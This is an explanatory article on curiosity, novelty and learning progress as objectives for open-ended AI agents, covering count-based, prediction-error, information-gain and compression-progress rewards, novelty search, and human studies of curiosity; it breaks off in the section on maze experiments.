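# Curiosity, novelty and learning progress as objectives for open-ended AI agents, and the problem of defining progress

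## Agents without an assigned task, and why progress must be defined

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that observes its surroundings, acts on them, and can change its behaviour through experience. Nearly all agents have a task, such as winning a game or steering a robot to a door. Since the early 1990s, some researchers have also built agents with no task and rewarded them for novelty, surprise or learning. They hope to create an open-ended process, one that keeps producing new and meaningful results.

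The idea comes from psychology. In 1950 Harry Harlow argued that rhesus monkeys must have a drive to manipulate things, because they would work at mechanical puzzles for hours without food or any other reward. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, recounts earlier findings that hungry rats would sometimes explore an unfamiliar space rather than eat, and would cross an electrified grid to reach it. Psychologists call such behaviour intrinsically motivated, and computer scientists adopted the term.

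### Observation, action and reward

Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error on a numerical score. At each step the agent receives an observation, say an image from a robot's camera, and picks an action. The rule by which it picks is its policy, π(a | s): the probability of action a when the agent's summary of the situation, its state, is s. The environment then changes, a new observation arrives, and with it comes a number, the reward. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of

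r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99 a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third of its face value.

Many agents also contain a world model, a component that predicts what will follow from the current state and a possible action. The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that organisms carry a "small-scale model" of reality on which they try out alternatives before acting. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) uses a software version of this idea, the Dreamer family of agents, whose policies train on sequences that the world model generates. A world model is also useful when there is no assigned task, because it provides a prediction error, the difference between what it predicted and what the agent then observed. The agent can compute this number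 in any environment, even one where nobody has defined success.

### Reward with and without a task

An extrinsic reward is a score for achieving something the designer or the environment specified, such as points in a video game or closeness to a target. An intrinsic reward comes from the agent's own experience, with no task specified. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, adds that an intrinsic reward must be calculated only from what the agent observes in its lifetime, not from hidden facts about the environment.

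Barto, Singh and Lewis show in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* that rewards can't be divided into those from outside the agent and those from inside it. An animal's brain produces all its reward signals, including the ones for food. The food signal depends on how full the animal is as well as on the food, and a curiosity signal depends on outside events as well as on the animal's ability to predict them. Singh and Barto's group doubt that any sharp computational line exists, and place rewards on a continuum according to how directly the rewarded behaviour serves reproductive success. For most engineering purposes, the rougher distinction between having a task and not having one is enough.

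Designers usually add the two kinds together:

r = r_ext + b × r_int

The weight b sets how much the intrinsic part counts. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) presents this weighted sum as the main way to give an agent an intrinsic reward, and notes that either weight may be zero. With b at zero, the agent is an ordinary reinforcement learning agent. Removing r_ext is a bigger change, because it leaves the agent with only the intrinsic reward.

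When the reward includes both terms, a poorly chosen intrinsic reward r_int does limited damage if its weight b is small. The task reward r_ext still pulls the policy toward the task, and the designer can monitor the task score and lower b. Without r_ext, neither safeguard exists. Changing b then only rescales the reward and doesn't change which policy is best, so everything the agent learns to do follows from the definition of r_int.

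The reward also stops being stable. Unlike a goal in football, which always counts the same, a surprise is worth less when it is repeated. *VendiRL* (2025) explains that r_int often depends on the settings of a neural network that is still training, so the same action in the same state can earn a different reward a moment later. Baldassarre (2019), in *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning*, finds the same contrast in animals: eating relieves hunger only temporarily, whereas learning a particular fact tends to end curiosity about it for good. He also notes that knowledge, unlike food, is useful only later, when the agent applies it, so it is hard to judge free exploration while it is happening.

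Evolutionary algorithms instead work on a population of candidates. They give each candidate a score, called its fitness, copy the high scorers with small random changes, drop the others and repeat. In biology, fitness means expected reproductive success, and nobody computes it. Some variants leave more copies than others, and whatever causes this is the selection pressure. Members of an evolving population don't have to learn, because the improvement happens between generations, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent changes its policy within its lifetime. The two processes can also be nested. Singh and colleagues let simulated agents learn from a given reward function, score each completed life by a separate fitness function, and search for the reward function whose agents have the highest average fitness.

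### Why leave the task out

One motive is practical, since curiosity can help an agent learn an assigned task. Suppose a robot earns a point only for opening a safe at the far end of a large building. An untrained robot moving at random almost never gets there, so nearly every attempt scores zero and the scores provide no basis for preferring one policy to another. Researchers call such rewards sparse, and Aubret and colleagues report that reinforcement learning with deep neural networks mostly fails when rewards are this sparse. A bonus for reaching unfamiliar rooms provides a training signal before the robot earns its first point.

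A more ambitious motive is to prepare an agent for tasks that nobody has thought of yet. Chentanez, Barto and Singh (2004), in an earlier paper also titled *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, wanted agents to build up reusable skills for later problems, much as children do in play. Recent work by Keller and colleagues suggests that something like this can work. They let agents explore Craftax Classic, a game of gathering materials and crafting tools, on intrinsic reward alone, then trained them on the game's real objective. After 500,000 steps of that training, their best agent scored 15.8. An agent trained from scratch scored 5.9 after the same number of steps and needed about 3.1 million to match it. The free exploration had itself taken five million steps, so it reduced practice on the task but not total experience. It is worthwhile if it helps with many later tasks rather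 than just this one.

Another goal is to discover things the designers did not know were there. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) connected thirteen coding agents, built on a commercial language model, to a body on a simulated island and left each of them there for thirty hours without an objective. The agents stacked blocks, laid out star patterns and set up a form of bowling. Six of them found that a block thrown in mid-jump picks up the speed of the jump and flies much higher, which the simulator's builders had not known was possible. The technique later helped one agent throw a block onto the island's highest point in 60 seconds. When the experimenters deleted every mention of the technique from that agent's notes, it needed 19 minutes.

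### Where the specification goes

Someone still has to define progress for an agent without an assigned task. An instruction to seek novelty is incomplete until someone specifies what the agent should compare with what, and in which respects. Two walks by a robot may differ in where the robot ends up, in how its legs move, or only in the pattern of dust on the floor. An instruction to learn leaves open which of the agent's predictions should improve, and over what period. If the agent is to do what is interesting, someone has to specify who should find it interesting. A designer who removes the task moves the specification into the definition of novelty, learning or interest, where it is harder to see. Surveying curiosity methods and related approaches, Cloos and colleagues write that "an engineered signal or generator still defines developmental progress".

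The experiments of Keller and colleagues, who tested 24 intrinsic rewards in the same agent design, show how much depends on the definition of progress. When the agents sensed the positions of their own joints and only had to control a simulated body, many of the rewards prepared them for the task as well as direct training on it. In Craftax, where the agents saw images and had to combine materials in the right order, the best agent scored 51 per cent as much as a task-trained agent before any practice on the task. Several rewards that beat random exploration in the first setting gave no advantage over it in Craftax, and no reward was best in every setting.

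The island experiment comes closer than most to doing without a definition of progress, since it had no reward function. But a file in each agent's workspace described the agent as curious, easily bored and keen to explore, which is a specification in English. The experimenters also ran five agents without the file. The language model had also learned from human writing, which is presumably where the bowling came from. Cloos and colleagues argue that memorised examples cannot account for everything, because the island was new to the agents and what they learned there helped them on later tests. That is a fair reply about the skills, but it leaves open where the agents' sense of a worthwhile activity came from.

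Intrinsic rewards are still useful, because one definition of surprise can serve in a thousand environments that would otherwise each need their own task score. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) acknowledges that such methods fix the standards of success less rigidly in advance. It also says that full autonomy, in which the standards would arise from the agent's own organisation, has not yet been achieved.

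### A world of four rooms

To see what a definition of progress has to do, imagine an agent in a building with four rooms. It can walk between them and stay in any room for as long as it likes. Nothing in the building gives the agent points.

- Room A holds a fixed picture. After a few looks the agent's world model predicts it perfectly.
- Room B holds a screen of random noise. Each pixel takes a new value at every moment, regardless of what came before and of anything the agent does, so no amount of study improves the predictions.
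- Room C holds a lever puzzle. A fixed rule connects the levers to a lamp, and although the rule is not obvious, an agent that keeps trying can learn it.
- Room D holds a machine whose workings build on the rule of room C. To an agent that has not solved the puzzle, the machine's responses look like chance; an agent that has solved it can begin to understand them.

Most people would want the agent to glance at A, ignore B, work at C until it has learned the rule, and go on to D. It is hard to find a quantity that produces this route. When the agent first arrives, B, C and D are all unpredictable, and the agent cannot tell from their appearance where effort will be useful. Once the agent has mastered C, the puzzle is as predictable as the picture in A. Much of C's value comes from D, because the puzzle is a stepping stone, an intermediate result that makes a later one reachable, often without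 resembling it. The agent cannot observe this value while it is still working at the levers.

Empowerment is an intrinsic reward for control over future states. Researchers measure this control as the maximum information that the agent's actions can carry about the next state, max over p(a | s) of I(A; S′ | s). An agent that seeks empowerment can keep using levers it has already mastered indefinitely, which Belikov compares to a person being hooked on a computer game.

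Researchers who want an agent to make progress, and not only to be in control, have defined progress in four main ways. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who introduced the approach in the early 1990s, and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer define it as what the agent learns, measured by either learning progress (how fast its errors are falling) or compression progress (how much shorter a description of its experience it has found). Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who devised the evolutionary method called novelty search, look for behaviour unlike anything that came before. In OMNI, progress depends on what people find interesting, with language models standing in for human judgement, and Edward Hughes and colleagues likewise define open-endedness relative to an observer. Singh and colleagues judge an agent's rewards by an outside result, the fitness they bring about, and Baldassarre similarly proposes letting a robot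 explore freely and then scoring it on a set of tasks.

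## The view that progress is what the agent learns

Jürgen Schmidhuber, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and their collaborators hold that something is interesting to an agent while the agent is still getting better at it. How interesting a thing is therefore depends on the agent and changes as the agent learns. An agent has nothing left to learn from a picture it knows by heart and can never learn anything from random noise, so neither is interesting to it. A puzzle is interesting until the agent has solved it.

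The psychological background is Daniel Berlyne's work in the 1950s and 1960s. As Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) recount in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Berlyne described curiosity as a drive triggered by novelty, surprise, complexity and incongruity. These four properties make a person uncertain and raise their arousal, which people try to keep at a middle level. Someone with too much arousal looks for information to resolve the uncertainty, and someone with too little looks for stimulation. Berlyne called the properties collative because a person can detect them only by comparing one thing with another, such as a sound with the one they expected.

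Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007), in *What is Intrinsic Motivation?*, brought together the psychological theories and a range of computational ones. They define an activity as intrinsically motivating if its interest depends mainly on comparing pieces of information, whatever the information means, and Aubret and colleagues adopt this definition. A program can make such comparisons without knowing what a lever or a lamp is, but it needs a formula, which Berlyne's account doesn't supply. Researchers have tried several formulas, each of which fixes a fault in a simpler one.

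### From counting visits to measuring improvement

The simplest formula rewards the agent for being somewhere it has seldom been:

r_int = 1 / √N(s)

Here N(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s, so the first visit earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1. Counting works in a building with a few hundred distinguishable positions. It fails with camera images, because two images almost never match pixel for pixel, so nearly every image counts as a first visit. The designer then needs a model to determine which images are alike. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) point out in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* that the reward depends completely on that model. They add that even where counting works, an agent that seeks rare states ends up visiting all states equally often, and its learning stagnates.

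Prediction error replaces the count with a world model:

r_int = ‖o − ô‖²

where o is the observation that the agent receives and ô is the one its model predicted. Once the model has learned what corridors look like, another corridor earns little, even if the agent has never been there. Schmidhuber's first curious systems, which date from 1990 and 1991, worked this way. A recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from earlier steps, predicted the agent's next inputs, and the reward was proportional to the network's error. Looking back, Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, calls the design optimistic, because it assumed that the network would improve wherever its error was high.

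A high prediction error doesn't always mean that an agent has something to learn, because errors come partly from ignorance and partly from randomness, and learning reduces only the part due to ignorance. An agent rewarded for its total prediction error will stay with a source of randomness that it can never learn to predict. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a television showing static. An agent can fall into the same trap without any randomness if its world model is too weak to capture its surroundings, since its errors there will never fall either.

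In further work in 1991, Schmidhuber rewarded the improvement instead of the error. The measure is learning progress:

LP = ē_earlier − ē_later

where the two terms are the agent's mean errors over two successive windows of time. The same formula serves for skills, with failure rates in place of prediction errors. Schmidhuber's program did not calculate this difference directly. It used a second network that learned to predict how much the first would change. Noise gave the first network wildly varying targets, but in the long run these hardly altered its settings, and the second network could learn that they didn't.

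The four rooms show the difference. Suppose the agent has spent two equal windows of time in each room, with these mean errors:

| Room | Earlier error | Later error | Reward for prediction error | Reward for learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, fixed picture | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, random noise | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| C, lever puzzle | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| D, machine that builds on C | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

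An agent rewarded for its latest prediction error prefers B and D equally. An agent rewarded for learning progress goes to C and later leaves on its own, because its errors there stop falling once they reach zero.

The length of the windows is a weak point. If the windows are short, chance alone might lower the mean error in B from 1.05 to 0.95, and the agent would get a reward without having learned anything. If they are long, the agent detects real progress late.

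### Measuring learning in bits

Information gain does without windows, because it measures how far a single observation changes the agent's beliefs. The agent gives each hypothesis h a probability p(h), and after an observation o it revises this to p(h | o). The gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the beliefs after and before:

IG = Σ p(h | o) log₂ [ p(h | o) / p(h) ]

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses. Suppose four rules for the levers in room C are equally likely, and one pull of a lever rules out two of them. The other two rise from a probability of 1/4 to 1/2, and the agent gains exactly 1 bit. In room B, once the agent knows that the screen is random, a new frame changes none of its beliefs and earns nothing, however improbable that particular frame was.

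Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber used this reward in 1995. Ten years later Baldi and Itti called it Bayesian surprise and found that it accounted for certain patterns of human visual attention better than some earlier measures.

An agent can only come to believe a rule that is among its hypotheses. Schmidhuber's example is the digits of π, which a short program can print but which look random to a learner that only tracks which digits tend to follow which. Measures of learning progress and information gain also usually don't include the length of the model, so an agent can earn reward by memorising what it has seen.

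Compression progress deals with both problems. The agent stores its whole history, and the cost of storage is

C = bits to describe the model + bits to describe the data given the model

When the agent replaces an old model with a new one, its reward is the number of bits saved:

r_int = C(old model, history) − C(new model, history)

Suppose the agent has recorded 1,000 times whether the lamp in room C was on or off. Without a rule, the record takes 1,000 bits. The agent then finds a rule that takes 60 bits to write down and predicts all but 20 of the entries. To rebuild the record, it needs the rule and the positions of the 20 exceptions, at about 10 bits each, which makes 260 bits. The reward is the 740 bits saved. If the agent then finds an 80-bit rule with no exceptions, it earns another 180. After that the reward is zero, even though the agent understands the puzzle better than it did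 before.

Schmidhuber defines subjective beauty as the shortness of a given observer's description of data, and interestingness as the rate at which that beauty increases. Schmidhuber (2007), in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity*, reserves the word "discovery" for an unusually large reduction in description length. His standard example is Newton's law of gravity, because one short formula shortens the description of every falling apple. General relativity shortened descriptions further by explaining observations that deviated from Newton's predictions.

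The agent must test both models on the same history. Otherwise it could walk from the noise in room B to the picture in room A, find its latest observations much easier to compress, and collect a reward without having learned anything. This test takes a lot of computation because the agent must keep re-evaluating everything it has stored, and the reward may arrive long after the actions that earned it. The ideal version would use the length of the shortest program that reproduces the record, called the record's Kolmogorov complexity, but no general method can compute it. Working systems use an ordinary learning algorithm as the compressor and reward whatever savings it achieves.

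### The case for learning as the measure

Unlike some earlier theories of art, Schmidhuber's does not assume that a pleasing work has an ideal ratio of expected to unexpected material. Listeners have nothing left to learn from a song they have just heard ten times. A song with an unfamiliar rhythm and tonality may be full of patterns, but listeners can't pick them up quickly enough. The best choice is somewhere between, at a point that depends on what the listener already knows, which would explain why people with some training in twelve-tone music tend to like Schoenberg more than others do. Schmidhuber's theory derives this preference for the middle, which Berlyne's account takes as basic, from the fact that people learn fastest there.

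The theory also gives a reason to build curiosity into a machine. A shorter description of the past usually relies on some regularity, which will probably help with later predictions and tasks. Schmidhuber argues that when external rewards are rare, designers should build in curiosity from the start, because the agent might otherwise need an enormous amount of computation to discover that curiosity is useful. He explicitly assumes that understanding helps, and sets aside the possibility that curiosity harms the agent.

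His evidence about people was informal. He learned to juggle three balls after the age of 25, and in a mirror he saw himself grin at each improvement, as one second of juggling became two and then four. He proposed a proper test, in which people would report how rewarding they found a sequence of events while learning to predict it. The theory implies that they should enjoy it most when their predictions are improving fastest, and not at all once the predictions are perfect or have stopped improving.

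### The room that looks like noise

The agent in the four rooms ought to go to room D next, but learning progress gives D a score of zero in the table, the same as the noise. Information gain and compression progress do no better at this stage, because the agent's beliefs about the machine aren't changing and it has found no shorter description of what the machine does.

If the agent masters C, its error there stays at zero, and every room then has a recorded learning progress of zero. Going back to D might reduce its error from 1.0 to 0.7, for a score of 0.3, but nothing in its records favours D over the other rooms. It could revisit rooms at random, which would waste little time in a building with one room of noise. In a world with thousands of sources of noise for every such machine, the agent would spend most of its time on noise. Shorter visits would waste less time, but the agent would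 then miss any progress that is slow to start.

Schmidhuber's advice to store everything partly solves this problem. If the agent has kept its old recordings from room D, it can try the rule from C on them and find that they have become compressible, without leaving room C. He calculates that half the storage capacity of a human brain could hold a lifetime of sensory input at about 100,000 bits a second, roughly the rate needed for a film at reasonable resolution, so storage need not be the obstacle. The difficulty is computation, since every new rule might shorten any old record, and somebody has to decide which ones to try.

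### Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity

Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, used learning progress to choose a robot's actions. A robot's prediction errors can fall without any learning if it turns from noise to a blank picture. To avoid counting this as progress, their algorithm, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, compares the robot's errors only with earlier errors in similar situations. The algorithm also determines which situations are similar.

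1. The robot records what it sensed, what it did and what it sensed next.
2. All the records start in a single region. When a region holds too many, the algorithm cuts it in two along one sensor or motor dimension, at the point that makes the outcomes within each half most alike.
3. Each region has its own predictor, which learns only from that region's records, and its own list of past errors.
4. For each region, the algorithm subtracts the recent mean error from the mean error some steps earlier. The result is the region's learning progress.
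5. The robot considers a number of possible actions, looks up the region that each belongs to, and usually takes the action whose region shows the most progress. Occasionally it acts at random.
6. It compares the outcome with the prediction, adds the error to the region's list, and starts again.

At first, learnable and unlearnable situations share a region, so their errors are mixed together. The cuts gradually separate them. After that, the robot makes no lasting progress in a region of pure noise and mostly avoids it. Because the robot occasionally acts at random, it may still try a situation like room D again.

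*The Playground Experiment*, by Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues, describes how the same group tried the algorithm on a real robot, a Sony AIBO dog on a baby's play mat. The robot could turn its head, bite, and swing a paw, and its toys included one it could bite and one it could bat. Nobody rewarded it for doing either. It began with disorganised movements, then went through periods of repeating one kind of action with little regard for the toys, and eventually bit the toy suited to biting and batted the one suited to batting. Its activities became more complex in an order that nobody had programmed.

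This is good evidence that learning progress can produce a sequence of activities that looks like development, but weaker evidence that it would do so in richer worlds. The designers had given the robot a few kinds of movement and a few simple sensor readings, so the robot could divide its experience into useful regions by cutting along one dimension at a time. A camera image has many thousands of dimensions, and a cut along any single pixel would do very little to separate one kind of experience from another.

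### Whether people follow learning progress

Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, gave people a choice much like the one between the four rooms. Their 382 participants played an online game with four families of monsters. On each turn, a participant picked a family, saw one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked, and learned at once whether the guess was right. In the easiest family, a single visible feature determined the answer. The second family added a feature that made no difference, and the third required combining two features. In the fourth, the food was random, so there was nothing to learn.

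Everyone took 15 compulsory turns on each family and then 250 turns on whichever families they chose, for a flat payment of one dollar. The experimenters told 196 participants to learn as much as they could about all four families, for a test at the end. The other 186 had no goal beyond finishing their turns.

To find out what drove the choices, the researchers modelled the appeal of each family as

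U = w_PC × PC + w_LP × LP

PC is the participant's success over the last 15 turns with that family, and LP is the change in success between the earlier and later parts of those turns. Each person has their own weights for the two terms. A model with both terms fitted better than a model with only one, even after a penalty for the extra weight, so current success alone could not account for the choices. The two-term model was the best for 71 per cent of the people who expected a test and 74 per cent of the others.

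Of the participants who mainly followed progress, 64 per cent mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35 per cent of those who preferred whatever they were worst at. The second group tended to get stuck on the random family. Telling participants to learn could have the same effect. Those who expected a test spent 37 per cent of their turns on the random family, compared with 23 per cent for the rest.

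These results support the theory only in part. The researchers sorted people by the choices they had made, rather than assigning them a strategy, so the better results may reflect some other difference between the groups. The average weight on learning progress was close to zero, at 0.08 and 0.06 in the two instruction groups on a normalised scale, with a standard deviation of about 0.64, so many participants must have had negative weights. Learning progress helps to predict what people do, but many of them did not seek it. *Autistic traits foster effective curiosity-driven exploration* (2024) warns more generally that group averages can hide the mechanisms at work in individuals.

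*Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2022) reports a smaller experiment in which participants were not told to learn. The 55 participants guessed where cartoon characters would reappear from behind a hedge, and earned nothing for correct guesses. The three characters differed in how scattered their hiding places were and how often they changed their habits. The researchers fitted a learning model to each participant's guesses and used it to estimate how much that person's predictions had just improved. People were more likely to leave a character when progress was low (p = 0.005). Novelty had no significant effect on leaving (p = 0.09), though Poli and colleagues conclude that it helps guide exploration overall.

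Earlier studies of adults had found no effect of learning progress on what people chose to do. In one that Poli and colleagues discuss, people chose freely among 64 games and reported how much they were improving. Their reports did not predict what they played next. They moved from easier games to harder ones and liked new games better than familiar ones. Poli and colleagues suspect that people are poor judges of their own progress, which would explain why researchers find the effect when they calculate progress from behaviour but not when they ask people to report it.

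Researchers also disagree about the formula for learning progress. In *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) argue that an agent should respond to the size of the change in its performance, regardless of whether performance improved or worsened. If someone rewires the levers in room C and the agent's error jumps from 0 to 0.8, ordinary learning progress is −0.8, which drives the agent away just when there is something new to learn. Using the absolute value, 0.8, would draw the agent back to the room. Chartouny and colleagues call for new experiments to distinguish between the competing versions.

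### Forecasting progress before spending the effort

All these measures are limited because the agent has to do an activity to learn how much progress it offers. A child with four toys can try each one, but a system that writes its own training problems can't train on millions of them to see which ones help.

Amayuelas and colleagues would call an agent curious only if it predicts how its environment will respond, improves those predictions through interaction, keeps the improvements, and chooses its actions according to where it expects to improve. For example, one agent investigating a new material might think up many varied hypotheses and test them in arbitrary order. Another might keep several competing hypotheses, work out what each implies for every possible experiment, and run the most informative one. Only the second is curious by this definition. Amayuelas and colleagues group current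 agents built on language models with the first, because their variety comes from random sampling while the underlying model stays fixed.

Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, meets the same need for foresight in a theory of how agents choose goals. He proposes that an agent should pick the goal g with the largest

U = V − V̂

where V is the reward that the agent would actually obtain by pursuing g, discounted for delay, and V̂ is what it currently expects to obtain. A goal that it has mastered scores zero, because it expects exactly what it gets. An impossible goal also scores zero if the agent expects nothing from it. The highest scores go to goals that are more achievable than the agent believes. Gershman argues that an agent would find this measure hard to cheat, since if it declared everything rewarding it would soon expect the reward and U would fall to zero. But an agent that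 knew V exactly would have no reason to believe V̂, so it has to guess which goals will turn out better than it thinks.

One option is to train a predictor of progress, as Schmidhuber did with his second network in 1991. Herrmann and Schmidhuber list three difficulties with this. The target keeps changing, because an object becomes boring as the system learns from it. Each training example takes a lot of computation, because measuring how much the system learns from an object may require a full round of training. When the system learns from many examples at once, it is also hard to tell which of them helped. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore ask whether past progress on an object can be used to forecast future progress.

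K^r(x) is the length of the shortest program that produces the data x within r steps. As r rises, this length stays the same or falls, so its graph is a descending staircase. Each drop is a breakthrough that required more computation. The data x consist of the agent's compressed past joined to the new object, so a drop may also come from a connection between the two, as when the rule from room C explains the machine in room D. If the agent has seen the staircase up to its present time limit, how likely is another drop?

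The answer comes from counting. Any description of x can be split into a model, which captures the structure, and the random detail that is left over. Of the objects whose shortest description is k bits long and whose last breakthrough required a model of m bits, there are roughly 2^(k − m), one for each way of filling in the random detail. Every additional bit of structure leaves one bit less for random detail and halves the number of such objects, so objects with late breakthroughs are rare. If the agent has examined all models of up to t bits, and the last breakthrough came at m bits, the chance of another is about

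2^−(t − m)

Herrmann and Schmidhuber call t − m the stagnation length. After a stagnation of 10 bits, the chance of another breakthrough is about one in a thousand, and after 20 bits it is about one in a million. In their analysis, the size and number of past breakthroughs hardly matter, and the best sign that an object will yield another breakthrough is that it yielded one recently. Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity and many later methods use the size of recent progress instead.

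The value of a further breakthrough depends on what kinds of objects the world contains. Herrmann and Schmidhuber compare three assumptions about this, or priors. The Length Prior treats objects as strings of bits typed at random. The Algorithmic Prior treats them as the output of randomly typed programs, which makes regular objects much more common. Suppose the best description so far is 1,000 bits long and the agent has examined models of up to 400 bits. Another breakthrough would save an average of about 2 bits under the Length Prior and about 300 under the Algorithmic Prior. It is also about 600 times as likely under the Algorithmic Prior, so the expected progress is about 90,000 times as large. Under the Speed Prior, which favours objects that a program can produce quickly, the chance of any further breakthrough is nearly zero, because the agent would already have found a faster route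 to compression.

The theorem concerns running times that no physical computer could reach, so Herrmann and Schmidhuber also ran experiments on three very simple systems that can in principle carry out any computation:

- 2-Tag systems repeatedly rewrite a string of letters by fixed rules. They ran about 120 million programs.
- Rule 110 updates a row of black and white cells according to each cell's neighbours. They ran about 34 million starting patterns on a ring of 512 cells.
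- Brainfuck is a programming language with eight instructions, of which they used seven. They ran about 2.3 billion programs.

They ran each program for at most 100,000 steps. Where several programs produced the same output at different speeds, they plotted that output's actual staircase and measured how much progress remained after each drop. In all three systems, the remaining progress shrank as the time since the last drop grew, and it was largest under the Algorithmic Prior. Under the Speed Prior, more progress remained than in the theory, especially for Rule 110, where every program has to run for a long time before it does anything complicated.

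The theorem behind the exponential decline measures stagnation in bits of model, not in seconds. Herrmann and Schmidhuber convert bits into running time with the Busy Beaver function, which gives the longest time that any halting program of a given length can run. It grows faster than any function a computer can calculate, so one extra bit of stagnation can correspond to an extremely long wait. The theorem therefore gives no rate of decline per hour or per training step, and the evidence for a decline at practical speeds comes from the three experiments. The formula also has an error that grows with the logarithm of the data's length. For a record of a million bits, that logarithm is about 20, so the agent can infer very little from a stagnation of 10 bits.

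The theory also assumes that a real learning system stays close to the best compression possible at each level of effort, and it ignores what the object is about. A mathematician may keep working on a problem after years without a result because it resembles others that were eventually solved. Herrmann and Schmidhuber reply that such knowledge amounts to a better prior, and that an agent without it can judge only from the staircase. They also expect that natural systems such as the weather, unlike their random programs, will keep yielding discoveries at one level of detail after another. For such systems, a long record of progress might matter more than the date of the latest advance, but nobody has yet defined a prior with that property.

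The simplest practical use of the result would be to track how long each activity has gone without an advance and drop those that have gone longest. This goes wrong in Room D, where the agent's early failures don't indicate its chances after it has solved C, because its compressed past then contains a new rule. The agent should then reset the timer for D but not for B, which it can do only if it already represents a possible connection between the machine and the levers.

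## The view that progress is behaviour unlike what came before

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley ask how a search can reach an ambitious goal, such as a robot that walks, when nobody knows the steps that lead there. The usual method is to score every attempt by its closeness to the goal and build on the best ones. They argue that this score is misleading when the goal is ambitious. They propose that the search instead collect behaviours that differ from one another and come across the goal on the way. On this view, an agent makes progress when it does something unlike anything in the collection, whether or not it has learned to predict anything.

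*Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (Lehman and Stanley, 2008) introduced the idea. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gave a longer account with further experiments.

### Deception and stepping stones

Suppose a robot starts 10 metres south of its goal. A corridor leads straight north but ends at a wall 2 metres short of the goal. The only open route first goes south, taking the robot 14 metres from the goal before it bends back.

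An evolutionary algorithm that uses closeness to the goal as fitness will do badly here. One candidate drives up the corridor and finishes 2 metres from the goal. Another reaches the bend in the open route and finishes 14 metres away. The algorithm copies the first and drops the second. The first candidate's descendants mostly stay stuck at the wall, because a robot that backs out of the corridor scores worse until it has covered most of the other route.

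This problem is called deception. Moving closer to the goal, as the objective measures it, leads to a dead end. The robot at the bend was a stepping stone, but the algorithm discarded it. Lehman and Stanley compare deception to a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when people try to pull their fingers out, so they have to push them further in before they can get free.

A designer who can see the maze from above could fix the problem by rewarding the robot for reaching the bend first. Researchers often train robots this way, on a graded series of tasks, but they must already know the route. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, which Lehman and Stanley also published in 2011, argues more generally that the more ambitious the goal, the less useful closeness to it is for deciding which way to go.

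Lehman and Stanley use "deceptive" loosely, for any problem on which a reasonable evolutionary algorithm fails to reach the goal in a reasonable time. Goal-directed search therefore fails on deceptive problems by definition. Experiments are needed to find out whether such problems are common and whether searching for novelty does any better on them.

### How novelty search works

Novelty search keeps the ordinary evolutionary algorithm and replaces its fitness score.

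1. The designer chooses a behaviour description, the few numbers by which the algorithm compares two behaviours. For a robot in a maze, these could be the coordinates of the place where it finishes.
2. The algorithm tries out each candidate and records its description, x.
3. It scores the candidate by the mean distance from x to its k nearest neighbours:

   ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

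The neighbours μ₁ to μₖ come from the current population and an archive of earlier behaviours. If a behaviour's score exceeds a threshold, the behaviour enters the archive and stays there. The algorithm then copies the high scorers with small random changes, drops the low scorers, and repeats.

The experimenter also checks whether any candidate has reached the goal, but only to know when to stop.

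For example, suppose the archive holds three finishing points, (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), and k is 2, ignoring the current population. A candidate that finishes at (1,1) is at distance 1 from each of its two nearest neighbours, so it scores 1. A candidate at (4,4) is at distance 5 from each of the same two points, so it scores 5. With a threshold of 3, only (4,4) enters the archive. A later candidate at (4,5) then scores about 3.3, because (4,4) is only 1 away, whereas it would have scored about 5.7 before (4,4) entered. Candidates in a new region therefore score lower as the search fills it.

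In the 2008 experiments, Lehman and Stanley set k to 15 and started the threshold at 3. If 2,500 trials passed without a new entry, the program lowered the threshold by 5 per cent, and if more than four behaviours entered in that time, the program raised it by 20 per cent. Every behaviour also had a 0.1 per cent chance of entering regardless of its score.

Lehman and Stanley give two reasons why a search with no direction need not wander forever. First, many different programs produce the same behaviour, and walls and physics limit how many behaviours are possible. A legged robot can fall over in only so many ways, and once the archive contains them, the robot can score well only by staying upright a little longer. Second, the search tends to exhaust simple behaviours before it reaches complicated ones, because NEAT, the algorithm they use to evolve the robots' neural networks, starts with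 small networks and occasionally adds a neuron or a connection.

### The mazes and the walking robot

Lehman and Stanley first tested novelty search in two simulated mazes, one medium and one hard. Each robot had six sensors that measured the distance to the nearest obstacle and four that showed the direction of the goal. It solved the maze if it was within five units of the goal after 400 time steps. In the medium maze, dead ends led close to the goal. In the hard maze, the correct route went through areas much further from the goal than the dead ends.

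They ran the same algorithm with three kinds of selection: by novelty, by closeness to the goal, and at random. Each combination had 40 runs of up to 250,000 trials. The means in the table cover successful runs only.

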